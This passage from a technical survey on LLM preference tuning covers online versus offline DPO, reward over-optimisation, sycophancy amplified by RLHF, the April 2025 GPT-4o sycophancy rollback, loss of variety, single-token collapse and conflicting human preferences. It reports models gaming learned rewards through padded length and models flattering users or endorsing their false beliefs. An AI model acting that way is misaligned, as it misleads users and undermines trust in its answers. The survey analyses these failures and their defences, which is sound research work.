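6. **Repeat.** The updated policy writes the next set of responses. Some developers also replace the reference model with the updated policy.

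Iterative DPO usually goes through a few large rounds, with many updates in each. Online DPO samples new responses after every update, and semi-online DPO does so every few updates.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They split about 4,700 prompts evenly across the rounds and sampled eight responses per prompt. In each round, they generated and scored about 12,500 responses but trained on only about 3,100. The whole run took 2.67 hours on four GPUs, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

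When DPO uses a fixed dataset, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and store them. This isn't possible with freshly sampled responses, so the reference model has to keep running during training. Human labels would also be slow and expensive to collect, since finding the best of eight responses takes at least seven comparisons. Most online methods therefore depend on an automatic scorer.

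### The comparisons of 2024

Early studies mostly compared offline DPO with PPO, which samples from the policy throughout training. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave safe responses 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses, which reduced the distribution shift, raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Iterative DPO from that fine-tuned model reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

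On general dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons with offline DPO's, lost 30% and tied the rest. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none and often produced meaningless code.

Those DPO runs had clearly failed, so they are weak evidence of what a well-tuned run could do. PPO also needed careful tuning. With a basic setup, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the success rate to 44.4%.

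Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training and changed only the source of the responses. A preference model trained on the same dataset labelled the online responses, so neither method had extra human labels. On four datasets, online training gave better policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model and reached a higher peak performance. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one fixed set for online training, so more tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage. However, they didn't equalise computation, and online training uses more.

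They then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither wider coverage nor higher-quality responses explained it alone, and larger models didn't remove it. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did reliably improve when it used responses similar to those of the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training.

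The benefit of sampling also depends on the starting model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh responses help most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. In the example above, the policy would need to move towards something like $y_3$, and a fixed dataset may contain nothing similar. When the reference model already writes good responses often, imitating the preferred ones can be enough. The paper also found that lowering the probability of bad responses, as DPO and PPO both do, gave a separate benefit on top of the one from sampling.

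### From offline to online on one scale

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated the choice between offline and online training as a matter of degree. The model that generates responses received the policy's latest weights every $s$ updates, and they varied $s$. Online training has $s=1$, and offline training never refreshes the generator.

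All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An answer checker labelled the maths responses, and a ready-made reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
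| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. Stale responses reduced performance more in chat, at least with these settings, and Arena-Hard scores were clearly lower at $s=10$ than at $s=1$.

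Zeng and colleagues conclude from the 2024 results that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary part of post-training. The newer experiment weakens that conclusion, because online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. Much of PPO's earlier advantage may have come from training on freshly sampled responses, which DPO can also do.

The offline responses also came from the starting model, so the gap isn't due to training on another model's responses. In chat, there were only 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 updates went through them about 47 times. This put offline training at a disadvantage because it kept using responses from the original model, while online training used new responses on each pass. A larger set of prompts might narrow the gap.

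Fresh responses also seemed to reduce likelihood displacement. In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the chosen responses' log-probabilities, and adding an SFT term to prevent such a fall didn't help. But online DPO often became unstable and suddenly diverged. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. If the reference model stayed fixed during maths training, responses could also become very short and less accurate.

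Sampling during training can supply responses that a fixed dataset lacks, but it doesn't add new prompts. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave 57.3% and a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than training on chat alone. These results all come from one starting model.

### How much of the gain comes from the preference model

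Iterative DPO extends offline DPO with fresh responses and a separate preference model to label them. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work gave the fresh responses too much of the credit. They start from a puzzle that Tang and colleagues also noted. A preference model trained on a dataset can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does, so its labels shouldn't help.

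The test used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. A 7B reward model replaced human judges, both to label the original pairs and to evaluate the final policies. The separate preference model started from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. It nevertheless estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

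One likely reason is that the implicit reward overfits more easily. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorised almost all of them, while the separate reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. DPO's reward adds up a log-ratio for every token in a response, so it has many more ways to fit a label than a model that outputs a single score.

Their offline method, DP3O, uses the separate model without sampling any new responses. The model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each existing pair really is better. DP3O mixes this estimate with the original label to get a target $q$, then trains the policy to match it:

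$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}}=-q\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Here $m$ is the margin from the DPO loss, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The formula matches conservative DPO's, except that the assumed chance of a wrong label, $1-q$, varies by pair. With $\alpha=0.5$, a close pair with $\hat p=0.6$ has a target of 0.8, and a clear one with $\hat p=0.98$ has a target of 0.99. At the start of training, the weights on these pairs are 0.30 and 0.49, whereas DPO gives both a weight of 0.50.

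The table shows results for the 2.8B model. The win rate is the average of two comparisons, one with the SFT model's responses and one with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Separate preference model | Fresh responses | Win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | yes | no | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by the implicit reward | no | yes | 66.8 | not reported |
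| Iterative DPO | yes | yes | 72.7 | 2.67 |
| Iterative DP3O | yes | yes | 74.3 | not reported |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. It closed only half the performance gap between offline and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. They report a closer match on Mistral 7B, with about half the training time.

In the same table, adding fresh responses also raised the win rate, by 3.5 points without a separate preference model and by 6.3 points when both versions used DP3O. Adding the separate model to iterative DPO raised the win rate by 5.9 points. Fresh responses and the separate model therefore contributed about equally in this experiment, which used small models and reported no margins of error.

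DP3O's results on larger models are modest. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates were 17.6% on Mistral 7B and 19.3% on Llama 3 8B, 2.5 and 1.1 points above DPO's. The DPO figures come from Meng and colleagues, who also reported win rates for SimPO that are higher than DP3O's on both models. Zhang and colleagues left SimPO out because it normalises for length.

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues are stronger evidence that fresh responses help. The same scorer labelled the pairs in offline and online training, so the presence of a separate preference model can't explain the 23-point gap on AlpacaEval. However, their chat reward model was ready-made and their maths checker had the right answers, so both could supply information that no fixed set of preference pairs contained. Each new batch of responses gave the policy more of that information. A preference model trained only on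 the original pairs has less to add, which may be why sampling fresh responses helped less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Sampling new responses can be harmful when the scorer is poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the original labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, though DP3O beat both with 59.6%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, below offline DPO's 37.6%, and got worse with each round. The scorer, a preference model, had learned little from such noisy labels, and every round trained the policy further on the scorer's mistakes. Checking the scorer on held-out labels before generating responses is therefore worthwhile.

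### Making fresh responses cheaper

Semi-online training is the simplest way to save time. The generator's weights stay the same between refreshes, so it can generate responses for many updates in parallel while training continues. The time saved depends on the software and grows with the interval between refreshes. It matters most for large models, which generate text slowly.

Developers can also avoid generating responses that contribute little to training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' combined chat and maths run, the program skipped roughly half of the maths prompts in each batch because the answers to each prompt were all correct or all incorrect, but it had to generate those answers first. Older selection methods also waste computation this way, since they generate responses to every prompt before choosing which pairs to train on.

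*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, a method that selects prompts before generating most of the responses. In each round, it looks for prompts whose response pairs would change the current policy the most, by estimating the size of the gradient that a pair would produce. A large gap between two reward scores is a poor guide because the policy may already strongly favour the better response.

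Computing that gradient exactly would require running both the policy and the reference model. In online training the two models can stay close, and the researchers show that when they do, the reference model has little effect on the gradient's size. DOTA's measure, preference perplexity, therefore needs only the two responses' log-probabilities under the current policy, which take a single pass to compute.

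DOTA cut total computation, including both generation and training, to about a third on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, without lowering performance across 13 tasks. However, wrongly labelled pairs also produce large gradients, because their labels contradict the policy's ranking, so a method that favours large gradients may select more of the scorer's mistakes.

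## Over-optimisation, sycophancy and loss of variety

A policy trained hard enough on any learned score starts to favour responses that the score overrates. This can produce padded answers, agreement with users' mistakes and repetitive text.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. A developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score had no error, the winner's quality would be about 1.77 above average. With the error, the winner's score is about 2.50 above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The remaining 1.25 is error, because a response is more likely to come first if the reward model overrates it.

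If quality and error follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of a response whose score is $s$ above average is

$$s\cdot\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It inflates scores but can't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared, which Gao and colleagues call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

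### The original formulas and a worked curve

Measuring the effect with people would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge of true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

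$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, respectively. Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors eat into it, so this $\beta$ isn't the KL coefficient. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi gives reinforcement learning a formula with terms in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\mathrm{KL}$, which is the original formula for best-of-n.

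The paper shows its coefficients only in graphs, so the following curve uses illustrative values of $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.25$:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$. With 60,000 samples, the selected response is hardly better than the best of four, although its proxy score is the highest of all. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.5$ would put the peak at a KL divergence of 7.4 and bring the score back to zero at about 55. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL value that is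 safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Results for individual prompts are less regular. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring response out of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

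Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

### More comparisons help slowly

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

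$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The proof treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving a policy by a KL divergence of $K$ can raise its expected reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The lower of the two limits applies. The result limits the gain but doesn't by itself predict the fall after the peak.

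To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). They selected among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. But $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. If peak gain were proportional to the square root of $\log M$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

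The study didn't train a policy or use human labels. It increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, keeping 300 pairs per prompt, so it can't show whether adding more pairs per prompt would help as much.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is still a score learned from a limited set of labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older direct method, and tried seven values of beta for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

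For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1B model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO over-optimised least, with little or no decline at 6.9B, as we would expect from its finite target margin.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well. The experiments therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula applies to DPO.

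### Length as the best-measured case

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut because it is easy to measure. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters who want information tend to pick them. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by adding words that carry no information, and raters who skip the later parts may not notice.

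DPO has an additional problem with length because its implicit reward adds up log-ratios over tokens. With a beta of 0.1, a response whose tokens are each 2% more probable than under the reference model has an implicit reward of about 0.4 at 200 tokens and 0.8 at 400. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of new responses much better for a 1B model than for larger models, and better when beta kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on the simplest features.

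A simple calculation shows how much of a reported gain length could explain. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If training leaves quality unchanged but makes the new model's response longer in 90% of comparisons, the new model wins

$$0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=58\%$$

of them. The whole eight-point lead comes from length. The real figure varies with the judge and the models, so a raw win rate means little unless the developer also reports response lengths or uses a length-controlled benchmark.

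Some corrections for length work better than others. Dividing log-probabilities by length, as SimPO does, and filtering for chat pairs of similar length, as Olmo 3 does, are both well supported. Adding a length penalty to DPO has a weaker record. In tests on the 2.8B model, it improved length-adjusted win rates, but the policy could still exploit other shortcuts and still over-optimised, perhaps more than before.

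Developers can look for other shortcuts with the method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which changes one surface feature of a response at a time and compares the reward model's choices with people's.

### Sycophancy learned from approval

A model can become sycophantic because of the models that wrote its preference pairs, but human approval is a more direct cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Take the best policy under the shared objective and sort the responses to one prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. The odds of agreement then change by the factor

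$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the reference model's responses and beta is again the KL coefficient. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. The best policy agrees 65% of the time at a beta of 0.25 and 97% at a beta of 0.1. If the reference model never agrees, the rate stays at zero, so a model that is sure of the facts has some protection.

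The reward gap comes from labels on pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, which can differ from the majority view. For example, a model might have ten equally likely agreeing responses and one correction. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is dangerous, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average reward is slightly below the correction's. Very weak optimisation therefore reduces agreement a little. At a beta of 1, however, the nine popular responses outweigh the dangerous one, and the odds of agreement rise by 35%.

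Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common as $n$ grew, and on the rest it became less common. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. The instructed responses may not be typical, but the best-of-n test used ordinary samples and supports the mechanism.

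Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example above, that penalty would be 0.5. They didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The correction requires a detector that can recognise both the false belief and the endorsement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

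Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when people label responses to their own prompts, because they tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. Thumbs-up buttons in chat products collect this kind of label.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

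The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

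Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't been asked to check for sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. No test before release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the positive user data and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check because it relied on user approval, which is much the same thing as the new reward signal measured.

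OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

### Preference tuning outside its training domain

Developers never have preference data for everything users ask. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, a study from January 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In the summarisation test, the preferences concerned Reddit posts and the new domain was news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each model's summaries with human ones. For Llama, the win rates were:

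| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on a teacher's news summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |

All three preference methods did about equally well on news. DPO had a large gap between Reddit posts and news because it did so much better on Reddit posts, so a developer would lose little on news by choosing it here. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude from the gaps that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in the training domain, while GRPO avoids this.

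Performance on news improved most with training data from that domain. In the last row, a larger teacher model wrote the preferred summaries, and the original human summaries served as the rejected responses. Using the teacher on Reddit posts instead gave only 62.9% on news, so most of the benefit came from the domain rather than the teacher's quality. A tenth of the teacher's news data worked nearly as well as all of it.

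In one of the other two tests, preferences about engineering questions transferred well to cooking questions, although a judge told to penalise engineering-style cooking advice lowered the scores of models trained only on engineering by three to four points. In the other, safety transferred poorly, and after SFT on cybercrime data, models responded safely to only 39% to 42% of prompts about violence. Training OLMo 3 to imitate the teacher's safe responses raised this to 95.6%, but a further stage of DPO lowered it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

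### Less variety and a taste for familiar text

The same study measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 articles. Its semantic diversity score is one minus the average similarity between summaries, so identical summaries score 0. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With the teacher's data, the score fell to 0.07 or 0.08 under the offline methods but stayed at 0.22 under PPO and 0.25 under GRPO.

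Some of this loss is harmless, because 16 good summaries of one article should resemble each other. Summaries of unrelated articles also became alike, which is more worrying. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's data followed a template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The teacher used this template at about the same rate. The judge still gave the student models the highest win rates, because it evaluated one summary at a time.

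*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, aligned models gave answers with the same meaning every time. Factual questions often have one right answer, so this figure may overstate the harm.

The shared objective doesn't by itself require a loss of variety. If two responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. However, raters may prefer one of two equally good responses. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favour text that a base model considers likely, even between responses matched for correctness, which the study called typicality bias.

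The effect on the policy follows from the formula for the best policy. If raters add $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to a response's true quality $q(x,y)$, where $\alpha$ now measures their taste for familiar text, then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three equally good openings for a story might have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\alpha$ equals the KL coefficient, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. A smaller KL coefficient makes the imbalance worse. More labels from the same raters don't help, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce their taste.

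AI judges may share this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is partly a preference for any text it can easily predict. The paper itself reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge, so using a judge with less post-training probably wouldn't remove the bias.

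### Collapse onto a single token

Variety can also disappear almost completely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., October 2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to driving situations by the severity of their consequences. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but when it generated text, 96% of its samples were degenerate, and nearly all of them repeated the meaningless token "textt". Under the same loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed by the paper's criteria, which also count models whose samples were mostly still readable but in which a single token had absorbed most of the displaced probability.

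The collapse comes from a shift in the model's internal state that is nearly the same for every prompt and for both good and bad responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A ranking loss depends only on that difference, so it does little to stop the shift. Adding the shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's output reduced degenerate samples from 100% to none.

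Ordinary DPO didn't collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how far each loss keeps widening the log-probability gap between responses. The gradient of a logistic loss is close to zero once the scaled margin reaches 5. The ranking loss averages log-probabilities over tokens and used a beta of 0.12, so it nearly stops widening the gap at about $5/0.12=42$ per token. DPO sums them over an average of 182 tokens, so with a beta of 0.1 the corresponding gap is about $5/(0.1\times182)=0.3$ per token. For SimPO it is 2.4. Full SimPO training from base models collapsed at three times the usual training length. SimPO didn't collapse when it started from an SFT model, but tripling the training reduced its win rate against that SFT model, as judged by a reward model, from 63% to 34%.

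The proposed remedy excludes the shift from part of the loss and penalises its size. It prevented single-token collapse in four base models, but simpler methods produced text that was just as good. On general chat data, the remedy combined with an SFT term won 65% of comparisons with the base model, against 64% for the SFT term alone and 66% to 68% for ordinary DPO.

### What the defences achieve

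**KL penalty.** In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty just made training settle earlier, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful for limiting the distance, and the law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3.

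**Early stopping** can avoid most of the decline, but only if the developer can tell when sample quality peaks, which training statistics don't show. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a DPO model ranked pairs and how good its summaries were. Across 17 of the runs in *ECHO*, better ranking went with worse samples (correlation −0.78). Developers therefore need to sample text at several checkpoints, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data, and have a judge that was not used in training compare the samples.

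**Reward ensembles.** Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the first example of this section, half of the winner's apparent advantage was real. Averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise that proportion to 80%, but only to 62% if half of the error variance were common to all four. Reward models trained on the same labels probably share a bias towards length or agreement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) notes that averaging had brought limited improvements in earlier tests. A more cautious version uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Both versions require running every reward model during training.

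**Refreshed reward models.** Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses addresses the problem more directly, because it corrects the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, and going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$.

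Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation decreased and true scores rose, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every design. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer than continuing from the previous policy, because continued policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

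Most of these tests use a large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so they measure how well a defence keeps the policy consistent with the labels. None of the four defences corrects labels that favour flattery or familiar text, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce those biases more closely. Addressing them requires different labels, a specific penalty such as the one for agreement, or a separate test for the unwanted behaviour before release.

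## Preferences that conflict between people

Even when labels are accurate, two careful people can want different answers to the same question. Standard preference optimisation gives each response a single score for everyone, so training settles these disagreements by a rule the developer may never have chosen.

### A cycle that no scores can describe

Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses to a prompt:

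| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can be intransitive even when each person's ranking is consistent. For example, a group may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one.

To fit these results, the Bradley-Terry model would need to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\ln 2\approx0.69$. This is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison and leaves the policy unchanged. Its loss is 0.693, the same as before training, while a model that could predict two-thirds for each winner would reach 0.637.

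If the groups are slightly unequal, at 34%, 33% and 33% of people, A wins, scoring about 0.013 more than B and 0.027 more than C. If A, B and C start out equally likely, the best policy writes A 38% of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 75% at a beta of 0.01, even though 66% of people prefer C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result assumes that people's rankings vary according to a model that includes purely random ranking as a special case. Three people who rank three responses at random produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time, and real people agree that many answers are bad, so the theorem doesn't show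 that cycles are common among the responses that matter.

### How a majority can hide a strong objection

Conflicting preferences can cause problems even with only two responses, because comparison labels don't record how strongly people prefer one. Suppose 80% of people slightly prefer an answer with a joke, which they value 1 point more than the plain answer, while the other 20% find the joke offensive and lose 10 points. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the joke wins 80% of comparisons, just as it would if the 20% barely minded it, and scores $\ln 4\approx1.39$ higher. At a beta of 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, even though the joke leaves people 1.2 points worse off on average.

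*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot learns from the preferences of mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training then removes this information from the chatbot's answers, although poorer students badly need it.

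They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response from the comparison pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, every response $y$ satisfies

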